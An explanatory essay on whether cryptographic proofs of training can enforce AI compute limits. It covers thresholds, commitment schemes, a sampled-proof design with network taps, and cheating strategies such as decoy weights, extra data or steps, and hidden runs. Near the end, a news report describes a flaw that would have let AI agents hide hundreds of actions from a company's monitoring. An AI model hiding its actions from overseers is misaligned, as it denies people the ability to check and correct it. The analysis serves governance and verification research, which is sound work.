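# Why cryptographic proofs cannot bound total training compute or rule out unlogged runs

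## Proofs of training and the claims regulators want checked

A proof of training is a cryptographic argument that an AI model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, resulted from applying a stated procedure to stated data from a stated starting point. The prover, the party making the claim, can keep the weights and data secret, and the verifier, the party checking it, does not have to repeat the training. Such proofs matter to regulation because several laws and treaty proposals set thresholds based on the amount of computation used, and outsiders have no technical means of checking how much a developer used. A proof of training could show that one recorded run followed its declared procedure and stayed under a declared amount of computation, but not that the developer carried out no other runs. A developer could therefore still exceed a limit on computation in a run it did not disclose.

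### Training compute and its thresholds

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations spent on training, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). For the kind of neural network behind current language models, a rule of thumb gives it as

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable weights) and D the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. The six has a simple origin. Running one token through the network takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards to find how each weight should change takes about four more.

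Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The rule gives 6 × 4.05×10^11 × 1.56×10^13, or roughly 3.8×10^25 FLOP. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) cites the same figure from Meta's technical report, which lists 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips for the run. The rule is approximate, and some models need an adjustment. For example, Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters but uses only about 32 billion of them for any one token, so N is 32 billion. Anyone with the finished weights can count N, but the weights do not directly reveal D, so an outsider depends on the developer's records for D.

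Regulators use training compute as a measure because more of it tends to produce more capable models, and because a developer can estimate it before a run begins, when there is no model to test. Large amounts also require expensive hardware, so a threshold exempts small developers. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier developers, sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP, as did a United States executive order revoked in 2025. A draft international agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that favours halting the race to superintelligence, would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. The training compute of Llama 3.1 405B was nearly four times the European threshold and 38 times the limit in the proposed ban, but below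 the Californian threshold.

Enforcement depends on what developers report. A company that crosses the European compute threshold must notify the European Commission, which has no tool for measuring that compute from the company's hardware. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues make the same point about the AI Act and the former executive order. They argue that an international agreement would face this problem with higher stakes, since rival states have less reason to trust each other's reports.

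A threshold rule depends on two kinds of claim. The first is that each declared model took the stated amount of compute and no more. The second is that no undeclared run exceeded the threshold, and it matters more under some rules than others. Under the AI Act, a regulator who could check only declared models would still learn something useful about them. Under a ban, compliant states have no prohibited runs to declare, so verification depends almost entirely on the second claim.

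### Commitments, Merkle trees and zero-knowledge proofs

The cryptography starts with hash functions, which turn a file of any size into a short string, often of 256 bits. Nobody knows how to find two files with the same string, so a developer who publishes a dataset's hash has committed to that dataset. According to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025), a commitment must be binding, so that the developer cannot later present different data as the original, and hiding, so that the published value reveals nothing about the data. A hash alone is not hiding if someone can guess the data and test the guess, so commitment schemes add a random value.

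To check one page of the dataset against a single hash, the verifier needs the whole dataset. A Merkle tree removes this requirement. Suppose a developer divides a dataset into eight batches, hashes each one, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair. This leaves four hashes, a second round of pairing leaves two, and a third leaves one, the root, which the developer publishes. To show later that batch 5 was in the dataset, the developer hands over batch 5 along with the hashes for batch 6, for the pair 7 and 8, and for the half containing batches 1 to 4. The verifier uses these to recompute the root and compares the result with the published one. With a billion batches, this proof needs only about 30 hashes. The proof gives no information about data that the developer never put into the tree.

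*OVIG* (2026), a scheme for checking training by rerunning parts of it, shows what a developer would commit to. The trainer keeps the large files (saved weights, optimiser state and training data) and publishes only their Merkle roots. The task description also fixes the random seeds, data order, learning-rate schedule and numerical precision, so that each step has only one correct batch and one correct update rule.

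Commitments fix the data but don't show what the developer did with it. Zero-knowledge proofs address this gap by convincing a verifier that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem as the user not trusting that Output = Program(Input). In a proof of training, the program is the training procedure, the input is the committed data and starting weights, and the output is the committed final weights.

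To build the proof, the prover rewrites the computation as equations over a finite field, such as the whole numbers modulo a large prime. Neural networks consist mostly of matrix multiplications, and each entry of a matrix product is a long sum. The sumcheck protocol lets the verifier check a sum of 2^n terms in n short rounds. In each round, the prover sends a simple polynomial that represents part of the sum, and the verifier tests it at a random number. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so a prover who lied about the sum escapes detection only if the random number is one of those points. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) draws these random numbers from a field of about 2^254 values. At the end, the verifier needs the value of the committed data at a single random point, and the commitment prevents the prover from making that value up.

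Soundness means that a verifier accepts a false statement only with a small, stated probability. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) calculates a bound of about 1 in 2^127 on this probability for a related proof system. Nearly all of that is the chance of breaking the commitment scheme, and the random checks contribute less than 2^-209. Cryptographers also require completeness, which means that an honest prover can convince the verifier, not that a log lists every run. Practical systems for machine learning are strictly called "arguments" rather than "proofs" because their soundness holds only against provers with limited computing power.

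### Proof of training and proof of learning

Proof of learning, which Jia and co-authors formalised in 2021, is an older technique with a confusingly similar name that takes less computation. The trainer keeps a training transcript: the order of the data, the settings, the random seed, and copies of the weights saved along the way. The verifier loads some of the saved weights, reruns the training from there to the next saved copy, and compares the results. No cryptographic argument covers the stretches the verifier skips, so Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, class the guarantee as statistical rather than cryptographic. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) cites work by Fang and co-authors that found "systemic vulnerabilities" in such schemes.

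The method in *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) records a compact fingerprint of the weights at every update and reruns a random sample of the steps. Its attraction is low overhead. On a model of 2 billion parameters, recording increased training time by at most 19%. Liu and Sharma dismiss zero-knowledge methods as usually too slow to be practical. But their own fast version assumes that the trainer cannot tamper with an obfuscated program running beside the training code, which a zero-knowledge proof does not need to assume.

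Labels in the literature don't reliably describe what a system proves. Liang and colleagues call their system a "zero knowledge proof of training", but the proof doesn't cover the training. The trainer commits to finished weights, an auditor then chooses some text, and the trainer proves what score the model gets on it. This may be a useful audit of the finished model, but it doesn't show how many operations went into making it.

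### How far proofs of training have come

Developers can prove small training computations today, and single steps of somewhat larger ones. Kaizen, the best-known proof system for training deep networks, dates from 2024 and handles VGG-11, an image classifier with 10.1 million parameters in the version tested. According to figures collected by Liang and colleagues, each training iteration took 882 seconds to prove and 130 milliseconds to verify. Earlier work proved the training of a logistic regression model with about a thousand parameters.

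The largest language-model training step proved in these papers is Liao and colleagues' step on OPT-13B, a model with 13 billion parameters. The step fine-tuned the model on a single example of text using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. Proving took 249 seconds on one A100 graphics processor, the commitments took another 554 seconds, and verification took under four seconds. OPT-13B accepts at most 2,048 tokens at a time, so the rule of thumb puts the step at no more than about 1.6×10^14 FLOP, about one 60-billionth of the European threshold.

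The preprint *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) describes folding the proofs of successive LoRA steps into one certificate for a whole fine-tuning run, at 17 to 31 seconds a step. That would be several times faster than Liao and colleagues' system, but the speed is hard to interpret without the size of the model, which Xia and colleagues list as not reported.

Xia and colleagues explain why proving training takes so much time and memory. AI chips are built for 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic, whereas proofs use field elements of 31 to 256 bits. The prover also has to account for every intermediate value, including all the gradients (the corrections computed for the weights). For one LoRA step on a model of 7 billion parameters, this took about 2.9 terabytes of memory, which fitted on a single chip only because the program worked through the network one layer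 at a time. Proving a LoRA step takes about a thousand times as long as performing it.

Nobody has proved a frontier pretraining run, the long initial run that produces a model's basic abilities. If the same ratio held for pretraining, a run costing $100 million would cost about $100 billion to prove. The true ratio may be higher. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) puts the overhead for training at a factor of around 500,000. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues have proposed a design meant to bring the trainer's share of the cost down to a few percent, but they have not yet built it.

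### Declared and undeclared computation

Cost may fall, and it is worth asking what a regulator would have if it did. Baker and colleagues' working paper, most of whose authors are at the research institute RAND, offers a useful way to divide the problem. It separates uses of large-scale computation that a developer has declared from those it has not, and splits each into two tasks:

- **1A:** verify that declared models and their outputs came about as claimed.
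- **1B:** verify that the declared models, data and code have the properties that the rules require.
- **2A:** verify that the use of known AI data centres is accounted for.
- **2B:** verify that nobody has hidden data centres, or large scattered collections of chips, that could serve for violations.

A developer might declare one run of 8×10^24 FLOP under a rule that requires notice above 10^25. Task 1A is to check whether that run produced the model as described, and Task 1B is to check whether it stayed under the threshold. A proof of training could in principle settle both if the statement the developer proves includes the compute limit. Task 2A is to check what the same data centre did for the rest of the year, and Task 2B is to check whether the developer has another data centre. The proof would be equally valid whatever the answers to 2A and 2B.

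Baker and colleagues consider only uses of thousands of AI chips over several months. That scope suits the European and Californian thresholds better than the proposed ban, whose threshold of 10^24 FLOP is the lowest of the three. An H100 running at 40 percent of its peak speed performs about 4×10^14 operations a second, so a thousand of them would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 29 days. A state enforcing the ban would have to look for much smaller operations than the paper considers.

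*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates both proof of learning and proof of training as still needing research and development. For negative claims, it instead uses compute accounting, which checks that the declared uses of known chips add up to what those chips could have done. Proofs of training help with tasks 1A and 1B, but bounding a developer's total compute is difficult because of tasks 2A and 2B.

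## What a proof of one run establishes

The strongest case so far for using cryptography to enforce compute limits is a June 2026 preprint by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, which gives the most detailed plan for proving a frontier pretraining run. The plan covers dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, trained in a single data centre. If the design worked as planned, a developer could prove both the procedure and the compute of a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B without revealing even the model's architecture.

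In the June 2026 design, the prover commits to every step as it happens but later proves only a random sample, which saves the time of proving them all. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2026) estimated that a step-by-step proof for the small image classifier VGG-11 over 150 epochs (passes through the data) would take 118,671 hours, or more than 13 years. The design's proofs also cover the floating-point arithmetic that AI chips perform, whereas the provers that Xia and colleagues measured first convert the model to integers or fixed-point numbers.

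### Recording the run

Before training starts, the prover publishes one hash:

R = H( H(specification) ‖ root(dataset) ‖ root(w₀) )

Here H is a hash function, ‖ joins two strings, and the two roots are Merkle roots of the training data and the starting weights w₀. The specification is a machine-readable description of one complete training step. It lists the layers and their dimensions, the numerical precision, the optimiser, the batch size, the seed that fixes the order of the data, and the pattern of communication between chips. The verifier sees only the specification's hash.

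A developer could publish R without owning any chips. The first-step proof, which Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call the genesis proof, ties R to real computation. The verifier picks random positions in the committed dataset after the prover has published R, so the prover cannot prepare the proof in advance. The prover builds a batch from the examples at those positions, runs one full training step from w₀, and proves that the examples came from the dataset and that the step followed the specification. This proof covers one step and gives no information about total compute.

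During training, the prover's chips hash six arrays of numbers in each layer at every step: the layer's input and output, and four arrays from its attention mechanism. For Llama 3.1 405B, which has 126 layers, that comes to 756 arrays and about 35 gigabytes of data per step. The prover combines the results into a chain:

a(t) = H( a(t−1) ‖ C(t) ‖ h(t) ‖ t )

C(t) is the commitment to the values from step t, including the updated weights, and h(t) is a tag computed from the network traffic during that step. Each link contains the one before it, so altering step 500 would alter every later link. When training ends, the verifier signs the last link, and from then on the prover cannot change the record.

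The record is useful only if rerunning a step reproduces the same bits, which ordinary training does not guarantee. Chips round after each addition, so the order of additions affects the result. With three significant digits, 1000 + 4 rounds to 1000, and adding another 4 gives 1000 again. Adding the two fours first gives 8, and 1000 + 8 rounds to 1010. Chips normally add partial sums in whatever order they finish them, and a difference in the last digit produces a completely different hash. The prover therefore has to force a fixed order, which slows training.

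### Proving randomly chosen steps

The verifier chooses a secret random seed before training and publishes a commitment to it. After signing the last link, the verifier reveals the seed, which determines the steps, layers and individual numbers the prover must prove. A prover who knew the seed earlier could cheat at the steps the verifier was not going to check.

For each selected step, the prover loads the stored weights and reruns the step on ordinary AI chips. The prover then feeds the results to a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which proves that a given program ran correctly. The program checks that the supplied numbers match the hashes in the chain, then recomputes a sample of those numbers according to the specification. It also checks that each layer's output is the next layer's input, and that the new weights follow from the old ones under the declared optimiser.

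Recomputing all the matrix multiplications inside the proof would take about 5.5×10^18 constraints (the equations that a proof has to satisfy) for one step of Llama 3.1 405B. Freivalds' algorithm can check a whole matrix product with a single random vector, but it needs exact arithmetic, and floating-point rounding would make it reject correct results. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues instead have the program recompute 4,605 randomly chosen entries of each product (fewer for attention products), reducing the total to about 2.6×10^13 constraints.

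If 1 percent of the entries in a product are wrong, the chance that all 4,605 samples miss them is 0.99^4605, or about 10^−20. That chance rises to about 1 percent if 0.1 percent of the entries are wrong, and to about 63 percent if 0.01 percent are wrong. Very sparse errors are a poor way to hide a large amount of computation, but they could matter for other claims about a run. The preprint lists as an open problem the smallest deviation that a cheating prover could exploit.

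### The network tap

The prover produces all the hashes described so far except the traffic tags. A dishonest prover could train a large model while producing consistent hashes for a smaller model that it was not really training. To rule this out, the design needs evidence from a source the prover does not control.

Servers in a large training cluster exchange weights, intermediate results and gradients at every step. The verifier installs a network tap, a passive device that reads the traffic on the cables between servers and hashes it. When a sampled number should have crossed one of those cables, the prover must show that the number appears both in its own committed array and at the expected place in the recorded traffic. Hashes for a run that never happened would fail this test because they would not match the traffic.

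Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also describe a version that uses programmable network cards with signed firmware. It would be easier to install in existing clusters, but weaker against an adversary who can tamper with firmware or the supply chain. They conclude that any regime facing well-resourced adversaries needs the physical tap.

No one has yet built an open, formally verified tap that can hash traffic at the required 400 gigabits a second. There is also no stable rule for matching the bytes on a cable to the arrays in the model, because the layout depends on the settings of Nvidia's communication software. Traffic between chips inside the same server never reaches the tap. The security analysis assumes that the tap reports traffic correctly, so it does not cover a tap that the prover has compromised.

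Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also relies on network taps, with the wider aim of recording every workload in a facility. As a prerequisite, the verifier has to secure the site physically by monitoring the cabling continuously, controlling who touches the equipment and inspecting components at random. Until zero-knowledge proofs become practical, Cankaya prefers to rerun sampled work in an isolated environment, with the proofs as a tentative second choice. The two plans evaluate the evidence differently, but both depend on trustworthy equipment at the site to collect it.

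### The running counter

To prove a compute limit, the prover adds a declared maximum, F_max, to the commitment published before training. Each step proof then carries a running total:

F(t) = F(t−1) + F_step(t), with F(t) ≤ F_max

The total starts at zero and increases at each step t by F_step(t), the number of operations in that step. The proof is invalid if the total exceeds the maximum. Each proof needs only one more addition and one more comparison, which takes almost no extra computation.

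The proof program calculates F_step from the specification by counting the multiplications and additions that the declared layers need for a batch of the declared size. It does not measure what the chips did. Suppose a developer spreads the 3.8×10^25 FLOP of Llama 3.1 405B over 100,000 steps, the run length that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues use in their cost estimates. Each step then adds 3.8×10^20 FLOP to the counter. If F_max is 4×10^25, the run finishes below the limit, which the counter would reach shortly after step 105,000.

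For a dense model with a constant batch size, every step takes the same number of operations, so the counter reduces to a multiplication:

F(T) = T × F_step

where T is the number of steps in the chain. The basic design proves only a sample of steps, so the total does not come from an unbroken series of proofs. It depends on whether the specification describes each step correctly and whether T is the true number of steps. The prover can set similar limits on tokens or chip-hours, or declare that the run contains no reinforcement learning.

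### Detecting larger models, extra data and extra steps

A prover who wants to exceed F_max undetected must misstate the model's size, the amount of data or the number of steps. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe a separate way to detect each false statement.

A prover could train a larger model than it declared, either wider, with bigger weight matrices, or deeper, with more layers. Wider matrices change the shape of the Merkle tree over the starting weights, so the verifier can detect them by requesting a single weight and checking whether its path to the root matches the declared dimensions. With extra layers, the last declared layer no longer feeds directly into the model's output, and the gradients it receives differ from those the specification implies. Extra layers split across servers also add network traffic. The shape check assumes that the prover committed the weights it is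 really training. If it committed a small decoy instead, the paths would match, and detection would depend on the network tap.

**Extra data.** Suppose a prover trains on α times as much data as it committed, spread evenly over the recorded steps. Only a fraction 1/α of the steps then use committed data. If the verifier asks to see the input at Q randomly chosen steps, the chance that all of them happen to use committed data is (1/α)^Q. The probability of detection is therefore

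P = 1 − α^(−Q)

If the prover used twice the declared data, α = 2, and seven openings give a detection probability of 1 − 1/128, or just over 99 percent. Reaching 99 percent takes two openings for ten times the declared data and 49 for 10 percent extra. Replacing some of the data does not by itself add compute, because the number of steps and the batch size stay the same. To spend more compute on the extra data, the prover would need more steps or larger batches, and larger batches would not fit the declared dimensions.

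To check for extra steps, the verifier counts the group communications between servers that the tap records. Each step of a run spread across many servers produces a known number of these, so the verifier can compare the count with the length of the chain. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe this as a comparison of two integers that "requires no cryptographic proof".

The step count therefore relies on a physical device, the tap. A prover could publish an honest chain for 100,000 steps and then train from the final weights for another 100,000. Every sampled proof from the first half would pass, and only the tap could show that training had continued. The count also works only if the servers communicate at every step. It would miss a run inside a single server, although a server with eight H100s at 40 percent of peak speed would need about ten years to reach 10^24 FLOP. A training method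 that synchronised many servers less often would be a more serious problem.

### The limits of sampling

If a fraction b of all steps is dishonest and the verifier checks k steps at random, the chance of missing every dishonest step is about (1 − b)^k. With 1 percent of steps dishonest and 1,000 steps checked, this is 0.99^1000, or about 4.3×10^−5 (one in 23,000). The full security bound also includes terms for breaking the commitments, missing errors within a step, breaking the proof system and guessing the verifier's seed. At these settings the sampling term is the largest, which is why Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call the scheme "detection-grade" and do not claim the error rates of around 2^−128 that are common in cryptography.

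A single bad step is much harder to catch. The chance of selecting it is about k/T, so 1,000 checks have a 1 percent chance of finding it in a run of 100,000 steps and a 0.1 percent chance in a run of a million. Missing it hardly affects the running total, because one step in 100,000 accounts for a thousandth of a percent of the compute. It matters more for the origin of the model, because a prover could replace the weights with those of a different model at one step and follow the specification honestly from then on. The later steps would all pass, and in the 100,000-step run the verifier would have a 99 percent chance of missing the replacement. The first-step proof leaves a similar gap, since it does not show where the starting weights came from.

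The figure of 4.3×10^−5 also holds only if the prover can open any step after training ends. The weights of Llama 3.1 405B take up about 810 gigabytes, so storing all 100,000 steps would take 81 petabytes. The design's cost estimate allows for storing 100 steps at a time, or 81 terabytes. Instead of storing every step, the prover could recover a requested step from occasional checkpoints, as in proof of learning. A third option is to check each block of steps before deleting its weights, but this requires a separate seed and deadline for each block, and according to the preprint, the 4.3×10^−5 figure does not apply to this option.

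Honest provers will fail some checks too. Chips occasionally flip a bit without reporting an error, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect between 100 and 1,000 of these flips in a run of this size. If each fell in a different step of a 100,000-step run, a random sample of 1,000 steps would include between one and ten of them on average. The prover could not reproduce the committed values for those steps, and a single flip looks the same whether a fault or a person caused it. Unless the verifier can distinguish random faults from deliberate changes, it has to tolerate some failures, and a cheating prover could try to stay within that tolerance.

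### Estimated cost and readiness

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the design would add 2 to 10 percent to the cost of a $100 million training run. Most of this comes from forcing the chips to add numbers in a fixed order. The team measured a slowdown of 1.6 to 8.2 percent from this, depending on the length of the text sequences, on a 7-billion-parameter model running on eight H100 chips. The hashing estimate of 0.5 to 1.5 percent assumes software they have not yet optimised. Their measurements leave out tensor parallelism, a common way of splitting individual matrix operations across chips. With current software, making its communication repeatable reduces the bandwidth between chips in a server by 64 to 89 percent.

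The proofs themselves are a small part of the estimate, because the budget includes few of the expensive ones. The preprint gives this example for a run of 100,000 steps:

| Check | Cost of one | Number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operation in one layer | $12 | 10,000 | $120,000 |
| One layer, forward or backward | $60 | 500 | $30,000 |
| Six consecutive layers, forward or backward | $360 | 100 | $36,000 |
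| One complete training step | $14,000 | 10 | $140,000 |

The total is $326,000, or about a third of a percent of the training budget. The 4.3×10^−5 figure, however, assumes a different set of checks, with 1,000 sampled steps. Proving 1,000 complete steps would cost up to $14 million, more than the upper end of the 2 to 10 percent estimate. If 1 percent of steps were corrupted, proving ten complete steps alone would miss the corruption about 90 percent of the time. The cheaper checks would improve those odds, but each covers only a small part of a step, so the improvement depends on how much of each bad step is wrong.

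A compute limit needs fewer checks, because the verifier can look directly for a larger model, extra data or extra steps. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the first-step proof, about ten data openings and the tap's count would together cost $15,000 to $25,000. Proving every step would eliminate the risk of missing a bad one, but at $14,000 each, 100,000 steps would cost $1.4 billion, 14 times as much as the training.

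These prices are based on the assumption that each chip can process a million constraints a second, which may be optimistic according to the preprint. They are also based on the assumption that one multiplication and one addition together take about 90 constraints, with a plausible range of 50 to 150. No one has measured either figure for this system.

The largest uncertainty is whether the central proof will work. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues state that nobody has demonstrated a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation (the calculation of how each weight should change) for a full language model in native floating-point arithmetic. They aim to demonstrate one first on a model with a million parameters, about 400,000 times smaller than Llama 3.1 405B. They call this demonstration the riskiest milestone in their plan and say that a fundamental obstacle would force them to redesign the protocol.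 Liang and colleagues consider proving every backward pass impractical for language models. Their objection is weaker against a scheme that proves only a few steps, but such a scheme still needs a working proof of the backward pass.

The preprint estimates that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months, compared with six to ten years for custom verification chips. That schedule depends on progress across 13 open problems. A related funding request, Manifund's *Postdoc work on building affordable zero-knowledge protocols*, seeks about $8,000 a month for one of the preprint's co-authors to work on the theory. According to the request, an implementation team still has to run the experiments and build the prototypes.

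The first version would also leave out much of current frontier training, including mixture-of-experts models such as Kimi K2, reinforcement learning after pretraining, and runs spread over several data centres. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think these could be added without a new design, but they acknowledge that the first two matter increasingly for what frontier models can do.

### The statement proved

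Suppose that the developers solve all these problems and a run passes every check. In plain words, the claim that the verifier accepts is:

> The prover knows a specification, a dataset and starting weights that match the commitment R, and a record of the batches, random values, optimiser states, intermediate results and network traffic for the T steps in the signed chain. In that record, each step produced its committed weights from the previous ones by following the specification on the specified batch, and its traffic matches the tap's tag for that step. The operations specified for the T steps add up to no more than F_max.

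The proofs establish this directly only for the sampled parts of the sampled steps. The verifier uses the sampling probabilities to extend this conclusion to the whole chain, and relies on the tap for assurance that T is the true number of steps.

Every object in the claim belongs to one declared run. R is the hash the prover published for that run, and it fixes one specification, one dataset and one set of starting weights. The batches come from that dataset in the order the specification sets. The optimiser states and intermediate results come from the steps in the chain, and the traffic is what the tap recorded during those steps. T is the length of the chain, and F_max limits the sum over its steps. The word "each" covers only steps 1 to T. The claim does not cover the developer's other chips, models or runs, so a second run elsewhere would not make it false.

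Other proofs of training have the same form. *ZKBoost* (2026), which proves the training of XGBoost models (collections of decision trees), defines soundness as requiring a successful prover to know a dataset and a valid model that the training algorithm derived from it. Tan and colleagues note that work on such proofs also assumes that the committed dataset is authentic. Establishing that would require outside authentication, trusted sources or additional proofs.

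The claim also covers training only up to the weights at step T. To apply it to a product, a regulator must check that the product's weights match the final commitment, or obtain proofs for any later training. If a company pretrains a model under this scheme and then improves it with reinforcement learning, the proof covers only the pretrained model and the compute used to produce it.

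## Why no proof can show that nothing else was trained

A second run elsewhere leaves the proved claim true, so a regulator might ask the developer to prove instead that no other run took place. No protocol can prove this if the verifier learns only what the prover sends. Proofs that take less compute or time would not help, as a comparison of two imaginary worlds shows.

### The two-worlds argument

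Suppose a rule says that no training run may exceed 10^25 FLOP. In world A, the prover owns one machine, uses it to train a model with 8×10^24 FLOP, and follows the verification protocol honestly. In world B, the prover does the same on that machine, but also owns a second machine in another building, unconnected to the first, and uses it to train another model with 5×10^25 FLOP. The prover never mentions the second machine.

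The argument has four premises:

1. The verifier decides on the basis of the prover's messages and its own random choices, and has no other source of information.
2. The second machine can exist and run without affecting the first.
3. The prover in world B is willing to conceal the second machine.
4. The verifier usually accepts the honest prover in world A, since a protocol that rejected everyone would be useless.

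The prover's first message is the same in both worlds. The verifier's first challenge depends only on that message and on its own random choices, so any given challenge is equally likely in both. The prover works out its reply on the first machine, which behaves the same way in both worlds, so the replies match too. The same reasoning applies to every later round. If the verifier asks outright whether there is another machine, the prover answers "no" in both worlds, truthfully in A and falsely in B. It follows that

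Pr[accept in B] = Pr[accept in A]

If the verifier wrongly rejects the honest prover with probability α and wrongly accepts the cheating one with probability β, then α + β = 1. A verifier who rejects 1 percent of honest provers will miss the hidden run 99 percent of the time. Tossing a coin would lower the miss rate to 50 percent, but only by rejecting half the honest provers.

Liu and Sharma prove that their verifier accepts every valid record of training with probability 1. In world B, the record of the first run is valid, so such a verifier accepts it and misses the second run with probability 1. A proof system can therefore be complete, meaning that it accepts every valid record, even when the log omits a run.

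Penalties for refusing to cooperate do not solve the problem either. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could treat a refusal as a sign of a violation, as nuclear non-proliferation rules can. This would discourage a prover from withholding records that the verifier knows about, but it would not affect the prover in world B, who answers every question and opens every commitment.

### Why stronger cryptography does not help

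Soundness protects the verifier only against false statements, and in world B the statement about the first run is true. Reducing the soundness error from one in a trillion to one in 2^128 would therefore not help the verifier detect the second run.

A regulator could ask for a proof that no other run took place. The proof program would then need a full account of what all the prover's machines did, and only the prover can supply that account. In world B, the prover would supply the account from world A. The program would correctly find one machine and one run in it, so the proof would be valid even though the account was incomplete.

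Proofs can establish statements about every item in a fixed list. If a log has 40 entries, a program can check all 40 and confirm that none exceeds 10^25 FLOP. But the statement "no other run took place" is about events that nobody has listed, so a program cannot check them in the same way.

### What a developer can prove about its log

Suppose each entry in a developer's log contains a commitment to one run's compute. The running counter bounds each run separately. To bound the sum without revealing the individual figures, the developer can use homomorphic commitments, which anyone can combine into a commitment to the total. The developer then proves that the total is no greater than Y. Akgül and colleagues suggest such commitments for disclosing coarse totals while keeping individual training examples private.

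The table shows which claims such a log could support, assuming that the proofs of the individual runs are reliable.

| Claim | Can a proof establish it? |
|---|---|
| Every logged run used less than X FLOP | Yes |
| The logged runs sum to at most Y FLOP | Yes |
| The developer has not changed or deleted old entries | Yes, if the verifier kept an earlier root |
| A particular model is not in the log | Yes |
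| Every run that took place is in the log | No |
| All the developer's training sums to at most Y FLOP | No |

The last claim fails because the total has two parts:

C_total = C_logged + C_unlogged

Suppose a log contains runs of 4, 3 and 2 ×10^24 FLOP. The developer can prove that they sum to 9×10^24, just under a limit of 10^25. If the developer also did an unlogged run of 3×10^25, the true total is 3.9×10^25, but the proof about the log is still correct. Because unlogged compute cannot be negative, the logged sum is a lower bound on the developer's total compute, while a regulator enforcing a limit needs an upper bound.

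### Append-only logs and non-membership proofs

One objection is that cryptographers can already prove that something is absent, using a non-membership proof, which shows that a given item is not in a committed set. Suppose a developer sorts its log by the hash of each model's final weights, and the hashes, shortened for the example, are 12, 31, 47 and 68. To show that a model with hash 50 is not in the log, the developer opens the entries for 47 and 68 and proves that they are next to each other. The developer can also prove that the log is in order, so 50 cannot be anywhere else in it.

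This shows that the model is absent from the log, but someone may still have trained it. In world B, a non-membership proof for the second model would succeed because the developer had left it out of the log.

An append-only log addresses the related worry that a developer might change past entries. Suppose a Merkle tree with four entries grows to eight. The old tree becomes the left half of the new one, so the developer can give the verifier the hash of the right half, and the verifier can check that combining it with the old root produces the new root. Any change to the first four entries would make this check fail. Verifiers must also compare the roots they receive, because a developer could otherwise keep two logs and show them to different verifiers.

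The log cannot reveal that an undeclared model exists, but these tools become useful once someone finds one. If a whistleblower hands over a set of weights, the verifier can hash them and ask the developer for the matching log entry. The developer cannot backdate an entry, so failing to produce one is strong evidence of a breach.

A log can also be incomplete without anyone lying. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems in 2026 and found a flaw that AI agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the company's monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. The review concerned agents' actions, not training runs, but software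 that records training could have similar gaps, and a developer might then sign an incomplete log in good faith.

### Proofs of solvency

Cryptocurrency exchanges have a similar problem with debts. After FTX collapsed in November 2022, unable to repay its customers, several other exchanges published cryptographic evidence that they held enough coins to cover what they owed. An exchange can prove that it controls certain coins by signing a message with the coins' private keys, but it is harder to show that it has declared all its debts.

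The usual method is a Merkle tree in which each leaf contains one customer's balance and each higher node contains the sum of the two nodes below it. The root gives the total debt. Suppose an exchange owes ten coins to each of eight customers but holds only 60 coins. If it leaves three customers out of the tree, every sum is still correct, but the root shows a debt of 50 and the exchange appears solvent. A zero-knowledge proof could also show that no balance is negative, which would stop the exchange from inventing accounts to cancel out real debts, but it would not reveal the three omissions.

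The omitted customers can reveal the omissions. A customer can ask the exchange for the path from their balance to the root, and the exchange cannot produce one for a customer it left out. If it omits 500 customers at random and each has a 1 percent chance of checking, the probability that at least one notices is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99.3 percent. An exchange that knows which customers never log in could omit those first and be much less likely to be caught. These checks would also miss a debt to a bank that has no customer account.

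Creditors therefore supply the missing fact, because they know what the exchange owes them and have a reason to check. An unlogged training run has nobody in the creditors' position. The people most likely to know about it are the staff who carried it out, and they may have good reasons to keep quiet. Baker and colleagues propose whistleblower programmes and interviews to learn what staff know, but rate the effectiveness of both as unclear.

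### Certificate Transparency

Certificate Transparency is a system of public, append-only logs in which anyone can look up the website certificates that companies have issued. A certificate is a signed file that links a site's name to its cryptographic key. Google's engineers designed the system after an intruder at the Dutch company DigiNotar issued a false certificate for Google's sites in 2011 and someone used it to spy on people in Iran.

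Someone can still create a certificate without logging it, but the system works because browsers refuse unlogged certificates. When a company submits a certificate to a log, the log's operator returns a signed promise to include it, and the website sends this promise to the browser with the certificate. Google's Chrome began refusing newly issued certificates without such promises in 2018, and Apple's Safari followed later that year. An unlogged certificate is therefore of little use for attacking people who use these browsers.

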